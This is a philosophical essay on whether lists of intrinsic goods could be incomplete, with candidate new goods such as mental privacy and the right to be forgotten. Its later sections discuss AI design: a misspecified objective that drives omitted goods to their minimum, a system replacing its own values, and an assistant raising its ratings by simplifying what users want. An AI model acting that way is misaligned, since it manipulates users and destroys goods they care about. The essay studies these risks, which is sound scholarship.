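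Michael Bergmann's version of skeptical theism claims only that we lack a good reason to treat known goods as a representative sample of all possible goods. The current entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this does not mean we have good reason to think they are unrepresentative. Howard-Snyder similarly distinguishes being in doubt about something from doubting it. He is in doubt about whether the number of Douglas firs in a certain park is odd, but he does not doubt that it is odd, since he is not at all inclined to think it is even.

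Bergmann claims only that we have no reason to think our list of goods is representative. A complete list would be representative, since it would contain every good, so the claim implies that we have no reason to think our list is complete. This undermines Aristotle's statement that "there are no others to have", but it doesn't show that our list is incomplete. Aristotle, or someone writing today, may have happened to list every good.

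Almeida and Oppy, in *Sceptical Theism and Evidential Arguments from Evil*, show that failing to find a reason of a certain kind makes it at least a little more likely that there is none, since we are bound not to find one if none exists. Likewise, when careful people look for goods missing from a list and find none, the list is more likely to be complete. How much more likely depends on how good such people are at finding missing goods. If earlier searchers overlooked goods that already existed, a failed search now is weaker evidence of completeness.

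### Two illustrations

The numbers in these illustrations are invented. They show how far the conclusion depends on whether the cases are independent.

Suppose that privacy, the love match, wild nature and authenticity each have a 30% chance of being a real omission, meaning something intrinsically good that no entry on the old lists covered. If the four cases are independent, the chance that none of them is a real omission is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. The chance that at least one is a real omission is therefore about 76%, even though each one individually is probably not.

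But some doubts apply to all four cases. If people make goods rather than discover them, or if autonomy and a few other old goods cover all the new ones, then all four cases could fail at once. Suppose there is a 50% chance that something like this is true and none of the omissions is real, and that otherwise each omission has an independent 60% chance of being real. Each case still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one is real falls to about 49%. If either all four were real or none were, it would be only 30%.

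*Illustration 2: four eras.* The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed estimating the chance that something will happen again as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *s* is the number of times it has happened in *n* trials. Suppose that four eras each produced a list of goods and that every list omitted a real good. By this rule, the chance that the next list omits one is 5/6, or about 83%.

The rule assumes that each era is a separate trial, but philosophers read their predecessors, and Frankena assembled his list from other philosophers' accounts. For most of the period, nearly all the authors were educated men who did not do their own housework. If they all missed the same things for the same reasons, the four eras count as one trial and the chance falls to 2/3. Even that figure comes largely from the rule itself, which gives 1/2 when there have been no trials.

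Laplace's rule also assumes that the old lists certainly omitted something. If the chance of that is only 76%, as in the independent version of the first illustration, and all the eras count as one trial, the estimate for a present list drops to about 59%. With the 49% from the shared-cause version, it drops to about 50%, the rule's starting value before any evidence. Both estimates may be too low, because they treat an old list that omitted none of these four goods as complete when it may have omitted something else. Still, the record changes the estimate much less than the figure of 5/6 suggests.

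### Did we pick the winners?

The four goods are well known because many people came to accept them. Other proposals for new goods failed. In 1909 the Italian poet F. T. Marinetti announced that the world had acquired "a new beauty: the beauty of speed", but hardly anyone now puts speed on a list of intrinsic goods. A fair survey would include such failures, and they should lower our confidence that any particular new candidate is a real good. They weaken the argument from past omissions less, because a single real omission makes an old list incomplete, however many mistaken proposals people made around the same time.

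A more serious worry is that we judge the old lists by our own opinions. Karnofsky, in *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, discusses the objection that future people will merely have different views from ours, as we have different views from earlier people. If opinions about what is good drifted at random, every past list would still look incomplete to us wherever opinion had changed, just as clothes in old photographs look wrong to us even though changes in fashion aren't discoveries.

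To show that moral opinion has done more than drift, we need evidence that does not come from present opinion. In 1449 Elizabeth Paston kept refusing a husband while her mother beat her, so she evidently thought something important was at stake, whatever her family believed. Rabbis objected to windows facing a neighbor's before modern defenses of privacy existed. Such evidence makes it more credible that a list omitted a good, but it is bound to be thin in a case like a forest that nobody sees, because nobody is there to complain about the loss.

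Some goods have lost standing, which makes the changes look more like drift in opinion, and less like accumulating knowledge, than if people had only ever added goods. But these losses don't support the claim that a present list is complete. If people were wrong to drop honor, a list without it is incomplete, and if they were right, present lists could still leave out other goods.

### Are there any important goods left to find?

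Most goods may already have been recognized. The new ideals with the clearest dates are authenticity, from the late eighteenth century, and a secular defense of unseen nature, from about 1900. If nothing comparable has appeared since, Laplace's rule is misleading, because it doesn't account for the order of the trials and gives an omission in ancient Athens the same weight as one in 1930.

However, we should expect a recent gap even if discovery has not slowed. A good counts as newly recognized only once many people accept it, and that can take generations. In 1903 Moore defended the value of a beautiful world that nobody could see, but Routley still had to argue for something similar seventy years later. A good first named in 2010 might not yet appear in any survey of the subject.

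Slow progress can also mean that people are looking in the wrong places. By the 1990s zoologists very rarely found a large land mammal that was new to science. Then in 1992 a survey team in Vietnam noticed the long horns of an unfamiliar animal in hunters' homes. It was the saola, a relative of cattle. The hunters already knew about the animal, much as wives knew what was wrong with the law on marital rape long before legislators did.

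Another worry is that the remaining goods are trivial. Anyone can make a list incomplete by inventing an item such as the pleasure of hearing rain on a tin roof in March. Philosophers of science face the same problem with rival theories, since a simple recipe can turn any theory into a "new" one that makes the same predictions. Stanford excludes these theories because scientists would not consider them serious alternatives. *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics* considers whether a similar complaint applies in ethics to "consequentializing", which restates other moral theories as theories about bringing about the best consequences.

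A reasonable test for adding a good to a list is whether it would change what someone ought to choose. Rain on a tin roof fails because pleasure already covers it. Privacy passes if a woman who is secretly watched for years is worse off even though she never finds out, since she would have no reason to object if pleasure, knowledge and friendship were the only goods. Neither example measures how important a missing good would be. Even if a present list very likely omits something, it may be very unlikely to omit anything that would change how people live.

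### Would unknown goods make every choice doubtful?

Almeida and Oppy think that appeals to unknown goods would undermine ordinary moral reasoning. Suppose we see a violent crime that we could easily and safely stop. We have an obvious reason to stop it and have found no reason not to, so we conclude that we should. But if there may well be goods we know nothing about, one of them might depend on our not intervening. Someone who took this possibility seriously could never move from the reasons she knows of to a decision, and it would be appalling if she let the crime go ahead for that reason.

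Howard-Snyder replies that anyone who judges actions by all their consequences is already in this position. He borrows an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which a bandit in first-century Germany spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Nobody could have foreseen that, and nearly everything we do has unforeseeable consequences. If we should still stop the crime, it must be for reasons that do not depend on knowing every consequence, and unknown goods need not undermine those reasons either.

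The argument from past omissions is also less threatening than the skeptical theists' reply to Rowe. Their reply requires that an unknown good might justify allowing a particular horror. Someone who says that a list is probably incomplete claims only that some good is missing from it, and has no idea which choices would promote that good. For all we know, stopping a crime would promote it and standing aside would destroy it. Unless we have evidence that points one way, we should decide by the reasons we know of.

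Unknown goods may still affect how easy we should make it to change course later. Williams argues that we cannot protect ourselves against an unidentified wrong by guarding against each possibility, because we have not thought of some of them. He recommends faster intellectual progress and institutions that are easy to reform. As a warning, he cites the Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861. If enough states had ratified it, the federal government would have permanently lost the power to abolish slavery. He prefers laws that expire unless people who have lived under them vote to renew them.

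He would also consider "accepting more compromises of privacy" so that researchers could collect more social and psychological data, if there were reason to think this would speed up progress. He acknowledges that future people might have to reverse such measures. If privacy is a good that earlier lists missed, the search for unknown goods could damage one that people have only recently learned to protect.

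## Which goods might present lists leave out?

A sensible place to look for missing goods is where technology is changing people's lives, since cameras and cheap newspapers prompted the 1890 defense of privacy. Technology can make a new experience possible, as spaceflight let people see the whole Earth at once. It can also threaten something that was so secure that no one had named it or asked for a right to it, such as the privacy of brain activity before machines could record it.

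Ibo van de Poel and Olya Kudina (2022), in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, describe how such a threat can change values. The change begins with unease that people cannot yet explain. When Google released its Glass headset in 2013, it promised wearers control over their own data. But the people around them could not tell whether the headset was filming and had to work out what privacy required in that situation. Van de Poel and Kudina call such a reinterpretation "value adaptation" if it spreads to other situations. They use "value emergence" only for a new value that is not an adaptation of an old one.

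Only value emergence could add an entry to a list of goods, and even then the entry might not be an intrinsic good. Van de Poel and Kudina define values as tools for judging situations, following John Dewey, who thought every end was also a means to something further. A society can need a new tool of this kind without having found anything new that is good for its own sake.

### The right to be forgotten

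In 2010 Mario Costeja González complained to Spain's data protection agency that a Google search for his name led to two newspaper pages from 1998 announcing an auction of property to recover social security debts. He said the matter had been settled for years. The agency let the newspaper keep the pages, because a ministry had ordered the announcement, but told Google to remove the links. The Court of Justice of the European Union backed this approach in *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014).

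The judges reasoned that a search engine gives anyone "a structured overview" of a person, built from facts that would otherwise have been very hard to connect. They added that accurate information, lawfully published, can become irrelevant with time. The person doesn't have to show that the link harms him. But the public's interest can outweigh his, for instance if he plays a role in public life.

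Being forgotten is an instrumental good, because people mostly want old facts to fade so that they can find work and start again. The CJEU did not require harm, perhaps because such harm is hard to prove. Costeja could not know who had looked him up and decided not to hire him. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the court treated being forgotten as good in itself.

The good behind the right to be forgotten is also old. Van de Poel and Kudina classify the right as value adaptation but admit that this is debatable, since a British law of 1974 already let people leave some criminal convictions behind after a set period. In 403 BC, nineteen years before Aristotle was born, the Athenians ended a civil war by swearing not to hold past wrongs against one another, though they needed no oath for minor matters, which people forgot anyway.

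More people now use the right. Poles sent Google nearly 24,200 removal requests in 2025, up from about 13,800 the year before, according to Polskie Radio's *Surge in Polish requests to remove search results* (2026). But most of the requests concerned false content, so the increase may not reflect a growing wish to have true information forgotten.

The right to be forgotten can also conflict with other goods, such as public access to court records, which is valuable partly because it lets people check what judges do. In May 2026 the Delhi High Court told search engines to stop showing certain court records in searches for a person's name (Srivastava, *Right to be forgotten*). The legal database Indian Kanoon has challenged the ruling (Thapliyal 2026, *Right To Be Forgotten*).

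### Mental privacy

In October 2021 Chile amended its constitution to require that the law protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a senator who had proposed the change, later bought a headset called Insight, which records the brain's electrical activity. According to *Girardi/Emotiv Inc* (2025), a case summary from Mexico's Supreme Court (SCJN), he used the free license and so could not export his own recordings. Emotiv, the American manufacturer, stored them in its cloud. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court unanimously ordered Emotiv to erase his data, the Thomson Reuters Foundation reported.

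Girardi's claim suggests that the good he wanted protected reduces to older ones. According to the judgment of the Supreme Court of Chile (2023), he relied on four constitutional guarantees, which protect physical and mental integrity, private life, freedom of conscience and property. People valued all of these long before anyone could record brain activity.

The amendment also leaves unclear what it protects. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* examines how far the protection extends once software has turned brain signals into a score or a profile. Suppose a company could infer a woman's mood as accurately from the way she types as from her brain signals. She would lose the same privacy, even though nobody had recorded her brain. The good must therefore be control over who knows her thoughts, whatever data reveals them.

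People had named something like this good before. Francis Bacon wrote that Elizabeth I did not like to make windows into people's hearts and secret thoughts. He was writing about religion, at a time when officials questioned people under oath about their beliefs. Anyone who agreed with Bacon could have predicted that they would object to a mind-reading machine.

However, mental privacy is plausibly an intrinsic good. Like the woman who is secretly watched for years, a man whose thoughts a machine secretly reads seems worse off even if nobody uses the recordings. Many people would think him worse off than she is, because he has nowhere left to be alone. If they are right, mental privacy is the most important part of privacy. A list that names privacy already covers mental privacy, but none of the five lists from Aristotle to Nussbaum does.

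In November 2025 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology (devices that record or alter nervous system activity). The recommendation treats "neural data" as a new category that needs protection and considers the possibility that companies might advertise to people in their dreams, according to Health Tech World's *Unesco adopts global standards on neurotech ‘wild west’* (2025). It is not legally binding, as Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* notes. Unlike Warren and Brandeis, UNESCO's member states were partly responding to harms that had not yet happened.

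### The right to disconnect

Smartphones let employers reach their staff at any hour. A French law of 2016 made larger companies negotiate with their employees about switching off work devices outside working hours. Since August 2024, employees of larger Australian companies have been allowed to refuse to read or answer messages outside their working hours, unless refusing is unreasonable given such things as the reason for the contact and the employee's role. The same rule has applied to small businesses since August 2025.

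This candidate reduces to older goods more easily than the others do. The biblical command to keep the Sabbath gave servants as well as masters a day of rest, and Aristotle wrote that we work in order to have leisure. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to "rest and leisure". French courts had ruled in the early 2000s, before smartphones, that an employee did not have to take work home and that an ambulance driver was not at fault for not answering his personal phone while off duty.

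A nurse who has to keep checking her phone all evening is not fully at leisure, even if no message comes. Smartphones exposed this problem, which doesn't show up in a count of working hours. But anyone who already valued leisure would understand her complaint at once. Being unreachable is a means to leisure, which may be an intrinsic good.

### Human-made work and human contact

Until recently, anyone who read a poem or received a letter of condolence could assume a person had written it, so nobody had to ask how much that mattered. Now that AI can write both, researchers can keep the words the same and change only what people believe about who wrote them.

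Matan Rubin and colleagues ran nine experiments, published in 2025, in which more than 6,000 participants received sympathetic replies written by AI. Participants who were told that a person had written the replies found them more empathic and supportive than the others did. Many participants chose to wait for a human reply rather than get one from a chatbot at once.

Many people also care whether a human made the music they listen to, even when they can't hear the difference. In a 2025 survey of 9,000 people in eight countries for the streaming service Deezer, 97% could not tell AI-generated songs from human ones, but 80% wanted AI-generated music to be labeled. In January 2026 the online music store Bandcamp banned music made wholly or largely by AI.

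Some of this may be concern for musicians' incomes, or an assumption that AI does worse work, and neither would make human authorship an intrinsic good. The case that it is one is stronger for a letter of condolence. Suppose a widow takes comfort in a letter and later learns that a program wrote and sent it without anyone's involvement. The comfort was real, but she now knows that nobody was thinking of her. She missed something close to friendship, which was on many old lists. Their writers had no reason to specify that a friend's sympathy must come from someone who feels it.

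Friendship does not explain why people value work by strangers. John Ruskin gave a possible explanation in the 1850s, when he praised the rough carving on Gothic cathedrals for showing the freedom of the workmen who made it. He was defending handwork against machines, so interest in the value of human-made things predates AI. Ruskin's contemporaries worried about machine-made goods that hardly anyone minds today, and the preference for human music may fade in the same way. The evidence is too recent to show whether people have noticed a real good or are only reacting to something unfamiliar.

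### Seeing Earth from space

In 1987 the writer Frank White named the "overview effect" that many astronauts report on seeing Earth from space. They describe awe, a sense that humanity is one, and a wish to protect a planet that looks small and fragile. In a 2006 study, Eva Ihle and colleagues surveyed 39 astronauts and cosmonauts and found that spaceflight had most strongly changed how they saw Earth. But the actor William Shatner, who made a short flight in 2021, wrote that he mainly felt grief.

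Cicero imagined seeing the earth from space about two thousand years before anyone did. In his *Dream of Scipio*, the Roman officer Scipio looks down from the heavens and finds the earth so small that he is ashamed of Rome's empire, which covers only a point on it. But Cicero drew a different lesson than the astronauts did. Scipio's grandfather tells him to stop looking at the earth and care about heavenly things instead.

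The view of Earth from space is probably a more intense form of an old good. Awe and beauty are intrinsically good on many accounts, and a mountaintop offers some of both. If the view also teaches people how thin the atmosphere is, it adds to their knowledge. Even if the experience has a quality that no combination of awe, beauty and knowledge captures, that alone is not a reason to list it separately, since a first taste of mango also has its own quality and nobody lists it separately from pleasure.

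### Studying the values of the future

In *Axiological Futurism* (2021), the philosopher John Danaher proposes studying future values systematically. He wants to map the possible systems of value and work out what might move a society from one to another, rather than predict which values will prevail. People can add or drop goods, widen or narrow the circle of beings who count morally, or rank goods and beings differently. Danaher suggests that researchers map the different ways of understanding a value such as equality, study what caused past changes, and use structured group work to overcome individual bias.

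In his own example, he expects a society that relies mainly on individual intelligence to prize self-reliance, one that relies on collective intelligence to prize group cohesion, and one that relies on artificial intelligence to prize leisure and play. These goods are all familiar and only their ranking changes, so the method seems better suited to finding new rankings than new goods.

Danaher considers the objection that people cannot imagine their way out of their own moral outlook. He replies that historians can understand outlooks they don't share. But historians can read what people in the past wrote, and we have no writings from the future.

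Jeroen Hopster (2022), in *Future value change*, objects that Danaher relies on a fairly fixed set of possible goods, such as pleasure, knowledge, friendship and food. Hopster thinks history looks more open-ended. His example is sustainability, which became a widely held value only in the late twentieth century and which he thinks does not reduce to anything in that set. Van de Poel and Kudina also treat sustainability as an example of value emergence. They trace the term to German forestry in 1713 and its global prominence to a 1987 United Nations report.

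Sustainability is a new concept, and people now give it much higher priority, but that doesn't make it a new intrinsic good. A sustainable fishery is good because people will still have fish to eat later, and perhaps because the fish will survive. Someone who already values food and wild nature, and who thinks future people matter, has these reasons without listing sustainability as a separate good.

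Hopster also wants researchers to concentrate on "realistic possibilities". A change in values counts as realistic if it fits what we know and has some positive support, such as a historical precedent or a plausible cause. He adds that when this research guides decisions, it should focus on changes that could do serious harm. This is sensible advice for an engineer, who cannot prepare for everything. But requiring positive support would exclude most goods that nobody has yet conceived, because nobody can find a precedent for something they can't describe.

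Björn Lundgren (2023), in *Two notes on Axiological Futurism*, suggests paying more attention to disagreements. That may be a better way to find omissions, because one side of a present disagreement may already recognize a good that the other has missed.

### Goods that only other minds could have

In *Transhumanist Values* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that just as chimpanzees cannot understand what it is like to be human, with our philosophy and complex societies, we may be unable to understand the lives of greatly enhanced people. Such people might have goods that we cannot now conceive of.

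Bostrom draws on the philosopher David Lewis, who held that something is a value for you if you would want to want it when fully acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. On this view, something could be a value for us now, because of what we are like now, even if our minds are too limited to become acquainted with it. Bostrom's argument therefore does not need value realism.

The comparison with chimpanzees casts doubt on only some lists of goods. A list of what is good for chimpanzees can be complete without philosophy, and a list of what is good for present human beings may be complete without goods that only enhanced minds could enjoy. Bostrom's argument gives reason to doubt lists that claim to cover everything good in any possible life, or everything good for people who might one day change themselves. Even then, some of the new goods might be richer forms of knowledge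 or beauty, which existing entries already cover.

Bostrom cannot describe a good that we are unable to conceive, and anyone looking for missing goods faces a milder version of this problem, because a good is no longer unknown once someone can name it. Mental privacy and human contact illustrate how careful people can overlook something they have always been able to take for granted. An author could add both to a list today, but adding candidates cannot show that the list is complete, because it might still omit goods that nobody has thought of.

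## Should AI be designed to leave room for new goods?

A philosopher who publishes an incomplete list of goods does little damage. Finnis left marriage off his list in 1980, and the omission didn't stop people from marrying. But a powerful AI system that acted on an incomplete list would devote nothing to a good missing from the list, and it might use up whatever that good depends on. It might also change people's lives so much that nobody noticed the loss.

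### What a fixed list costs

Suppose a system has 100 units of resources to divide between two goods, but only one is on its list. It gives all 100 units to the listed good. How much value is lost depends on whether more of one good can make up for a lack of the other.

The table shows the total value of three divisions under three assumptions about how the goods combine. Only figures in the same row are comparable.

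| Total value is | 100 to the listed good, 0 to the other | 90 and 10 | 50 and 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the sum of the units | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| the sum of the square roots | 10 | 12.6 | 14.1 |
| the square root of the product | 0 | 30 | 50 |

If the goods are perfect substitutes, leaving one out loses no value. If value is the sum of the square roots of the amounts, each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before, and the system achieves 10 when it could have achieved 14.1. If value is the square root of the product of the amounts, each good is worthless without the other, and the system achieves 0 when it could have achieved 50.

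Comfort and freedom may be close to that last case, since few people would want a life with every comfort and no freedom. Most newly recognized goods look more like the case with the sum of square roots, because people had good lives before anyone had named privacy as a good. But people can have a good before anyone names it. A villager who walked alone in the fields had some privacy, and a powerful system might leave him none.

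Setting aside even ten units for the unlisted good recovers roughly 60% of the loss under either of the two assumptions that produce a loss. Nobody knows what to spend those units on, but the system could leave them for people to use as they like. If people waste nine and happen to spend one on the unlisted good, the totals under the two assumptions are about 10.5 and 9.5, still higher than the 10 and 0 that result from setting nothing aside.

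*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gave an early mathematical proof of a more general result. In its model, a person would like more of each of several attributes of the world, but physical limits force trade-offs. A robot pursues a goal that mentions only some of these attributes. If the robot's changes settle into a final state, every attribute that the goal leaves out ends at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the robot could give up a little of that attribute to get more of one that the goal mentions.

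This may do no great harm if the lowest level is tolerable. A further theorem gives the conditions under which the person's losses have no limit. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and some attribute that the goal omits must be able to fall very low. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the designers of a website that recommends content care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety and the community's well-being, but the system's goal includes only two of these. Whichever two they choose, total value eventually falls below where it started.

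In the example with 100 units, the unlisted good merely gets nothing, but in this model it may start out in good condition, and the robot takes resources away from it, as Routley's last generation did to the forests.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study two remedies. In the first, the robot leaves everything outside its goal exactly as it was, so any gain by its own measure can be a real gain. In the second, the person keeps changing the goal to include whatever matters most to her at the moment. The second remedy works near the current state of the world, provided the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for her to react.

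Changing the goal would not protect a good that nobody has recognized. In the model, the person knows what she cares about but cannot write it all down. People who have not recognized a good may watch it disappear without asking for a new goal. Leaving things alone would protect such a good, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things.

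### How AI could entrench present values

Developers usually train a language model on human writing, and then often on people's judgments about which of its responses are better, rather than giving it a list of goods. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers about aligning AI with human values and found that most do not define values and rely heavily on preferences instead. Preferences used in place of a list are incomplete in the same way, because people seldom prefer a response for serving a good they have not recognized.

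This could lead to value lock-in, where one set of values becomes so entrenched that later correction is very unlikely. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argued that present systems already pose this risk, because models pick up the moral blind spots of the people who train them and then influence the beliefs of the people who use them.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis*, a 2025 paper also led by Qiu, describes this as a feedback loop. Models learn what people believe, repeat it to users, and later learn from what those users write. In records of real conversations with GPT models, Qiu and his coauthors found that the diversity of ideas dropped suddenly after new versions came out and stayed lower. That fits the hypothesis, but a new version may also attract different users or tasks. A narrower range of ideas is also far from a set of values that nobody can correct.

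An AI system could make unrecognized goods harder to notice without forbidding anything. People come to recognize a good when someone is free to live differently, can describe what she has found, and is listened to. Suppose Carmita Wood had been able to ask an assistant trained on everything written before 1975 why she had left her job at Cornell. Like her, it would not have had the term "sexual harassment", and it might have satisfied her with a fluent answer about stress. But an assistant that talked to thousands of women could have detected that they were all describing the same thing. Much depends on whether designers aim for AI that finds new goods itself, helps people find them, or merely avoids hindering the search.

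### AI that finds goods itself

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky warned in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) against giving a powerful AI a short list of moral principles. He wrote that even if the AI followed the list as intended, "you'd lose everything that wasn't in the Ten Commandments". He compared human psychology to a sum with hundreds of terms, of which the programmers had copied ten.

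Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were more the people we wish to be, and had grown up further together. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to moral mistakes. He wanted the process to run far enough ahead to discover which of our normal practices later generations would regard as crimes.

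It is unclear whether such an AI, run in 1449 during the dispute over Elizabeth Paston's marriage, would have found the goods that older lists omitted. Elizabeth's mother already knew that her daughter objected, so more information about the objection would not have changed her mind. A wiser version of her mother might have been ashamed of the beatings, but values can often develop in more than one direction. Yudkowsky calls this unpredictability "spread", and he wanted the AI to leave options open where spread is large.

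It also matters whether people discover goods or make them. Better-informed people might converge on a good that already exists, but if a good depends on a practice, the AI would have to predict the practice and what taking part in it would be like. The experiment with the mice suggested that imagination is a poor substitute for that experience.

Yudkowsky gave sensible advice about acting on such predictions. Suppose our distant future selves will probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot understand. He thought this was a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Likewise, someone in 1700 who predicted the later love of wilderness would have had a reason to leave some forests standing, but not to force people into them. Yudkowsky soon had doubts about building such rules into an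 AI from the start, and his essay included a remark that it was already obsolete.

*ProgressGym* was a more practical attempt to make AI anticipate moral change. Qiu and colleagues collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022 and used it to train 18 language models, a smaller and a larger one for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. These models stand in for the people of their time. The researchers then set three tasks for AI systems that learn from them:

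1. keep up with people's values as they change from century to century;
2. predict the values of later centuries;
3. interact with the simulated people, who are influenced in turn, so that their values move toward those of later centuries and not backward.

The historical models are rough substitutes for real people. All of them are built from Llama 3, a modern model, so the thirteenth-century version had already learned a great deal about later times. Legal documents supply about two thirds of the text, and laws are an unreliable record of what people value.

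A more basic limitation is that *ProgressGym* measures values on 19 fixed scales. They include reluctance to kill, keeping promises, loyalty, purity, and sympathy for "traditional" or "modern" views, but none is about privacy or wild nature. An AI system could predict every score perfectly and still miss both. The scales can track how much weight people give to values the researchers already had in mind, but they cannot register a good the researchers left out.

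Another approach lets AI propose values and people judge them. *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, a 2024 post by the researchers behind the paper, describes a trial with a representative sample of 500 Americans. A language model interviewed them about what mattered in answering difficult requests, such as one for advice about abortion, and participants judged which values were wiser. The values of women who had sought such advice were often rated among the wisest, although nobody had labeled these women as experts. This is encouraging because societies have often missed goods by ignoring people with the relevant experience. The researchers hope that a much more capable AI could one day suggest new values for people to check in the same way.

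However, people can reject a good suggestion. A panel of sixteenth-century fathers would probably have voted down the idea that a daughter may choose her own husband, so the check would work better if the panel included the daughters as well.

### AI that helps people find goods

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, argue that AI alignment research has focused too much on preventing harm. They compare it to psychology for much of the twentieth century, when researchers studied mental illness and paid little attention to living well. The group includes researchers from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They want AI that actively supports human flourishing, but they worry that it could become paternalistic and steer everyone toward the same narrow set of values. They therefore insist that users choose what the AI helps them pursue. A user could ask it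 to hold her to her long-term goals or simply to follow her instructions.

This would avoid imposing one list on everybody, but each user's own list could still be incomplete. Before his breakdown, the young Mill would have asked for help with social reform, and an assistant that kept him strictly to that goal would never have shown him Wordsworth. He could hardly have asked for something whose importance he did not yet understand.

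An assistant can help with this by offering things the user did not ask for, but unrequested guidance also makes people worry about paternalism. A good librarian handles the problem fairly well by putting an unexpected book within reach and not minding if the reader ignores it. A company that earns more when people accept what it offers has a harder time offering without steering.

Measuring success raises the problem of a fixed list of goods again. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, research on flourishing covers health, life satisfaction, meaning, character and close relationships. Developers who trained a model to raise people's scores on those measures would still be optimizing for a fixed list, though a better one than clicks or watch time. The researchers are not committed to that mistake, because they leave the choice of targets to future work and call for continual adaptation.

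### AI that only keeps the search open

The least ambitious aim is to avoid preventing people from finding and acting on new goods later. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed something like this for humanity as a whole. According to *The Precipice*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ord thinks people should first reduce the risk of extinction and similar catastrophes, then begin a "Long Reflection" in which they work out what the best future would be. *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry, quotes Ord's suggestion that this should take "centuries (or more)" and the philosopher William MacAskill's that it should take perhaps a million years.

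In an essay for the research organization Forethought, MacAskill treats the Long Reflection as one form of "viatopia", a state from which people could go on to reach an excellent future. He compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life but knows that a good education will keep her options open. Forethought's *Better Futures* includes "explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways to keep options open. This idea is close to Williams's expiring laws.

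An AI system would need much less moral insight to avoid irreversible losses than to find new goods. It would not have to know why an ancient forest is valuable, only that the forest would be hard to replace once cut down. But almost everything people do is partly irreversible, so someone would still have to decide which losses are serious enough to prevent. Delay can also do irreversible harm, for instance when people die while others deliberate.

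People also learn by living differently, and a period of reflection made up only of debate would miss what they learn. To be useful, the period would have to include experiments in living, with enough resources for people to try ways of life that most others consider pointless. The ten units that the system left alone in the earlier example could supply those resources.

*Notes on the possibility of moral progress* (2026), from the newsletter Philosophical Multicore, raises the political problem that a long reflection would give amoral people more time to seize power. It considers an alternative in which every person controls an equal share of the universe's resources and people cooperate if they want to, and it suggests this could turn out better or worse than a long reflection. Equal shares would let the few people who have noticed a new good support it without persuading anyone else. But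 most people might spend nothing on goods that benefit nobody they know.

### Telling discovery from drift

Anyone who wants AI to find new goods has to explain how it would distinguish a discovery from a mere change in opinion. *ProgressGym* largely avoids the question by scoring closeness to later values as progress. When people came to care less about purity, an AI that had predicted the change would have scored higher whether or not they were right to care less. The scoring gives extra weight to the more distant future, which reduces the effect of mistakes that people later corrected but not of those they still make.

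People asked to approve an outcome in advance might reject a good one. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000, and thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He expects any good future to contain something that horrifies us, so horror alone is not evidence that a change is bad. He considered having a "Last Judge" approve or reject the predicted outcome, but the judge, like the abolitionists, could recoil from a good change.

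Facts may settle some cases. Philosophical Multicore expects that learning more facts, for instance about consciousness, would end most moral disagreements. But it finds no way to resolve whether anything other than an experience can be good or bad in itself. The value of a forest that nobody sees depends on that question, so better AI research on consciousness might not settle the disagreement between Sidgwick and Moore about it.

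AI could be more useful in looking for evidence that does not come from present opinion. It could search court records, letters and religious texts in many languages for people who objected to being watched, or to being married against their will, long before their society agreed with them. Such a search would be better at finding goods that past societies overlooked than goods we overlook now, though people writing today may also be complaining about things that hardly anyone takes seriously. A strong point in favor of designing AI only to keep the search for new goods open is that it wouldn't have to judge whether a moral change is a discovery.

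### People who learn their values from AI

If an AI system learns what is good from people, and people learn it from the AI, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. The villagers' approval of Robert Owen's experiment at New Lanark was similarly weak evidence that the experiment was good. More than a billion people use AI platforms each month, according to Laukkonen and colleagues, so AI's influence could be far wider than Owen's.

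The third *ProgressGym* task tries to reproduce this influence by training the simulated people on what the AI tells them. A commenter on *New paper on aligning AI with human values* raised the same concern, warning against letting an AI's suggested changes turn into a feedback loop.

This can go wrong even if an AI doesn't intend to manipulate anyone. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) point out that a system might prefer to replace its values with ones that are easier to satisfy, and might seek out arguments that lead to them. Similarly, a system that tries to satisfy people could do better by making their wishes simpler. For example, an assistant that never left people alone would get better ratings if they gradually stopped wanting time alone.

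The effect would also be hard to measure. Researchers could measure the influence of Brazilian soap operas because some areas did not yet receive the TV signal. If nearly everyone relies on similar AI assistants, there will be no comparable group without them. This is a practical reason to want a variety of AI systems with different values, and to make it easy for communities to do without them.

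### Do human values deserve to be extended?

Leaving people room to develop their values is a good idea only if they are likely to develop them well. Dale and Saad doubt that human preferences are the right target for AI. They point out that some people are sadists, and given humanity's moral record, they think AI aligned with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one.

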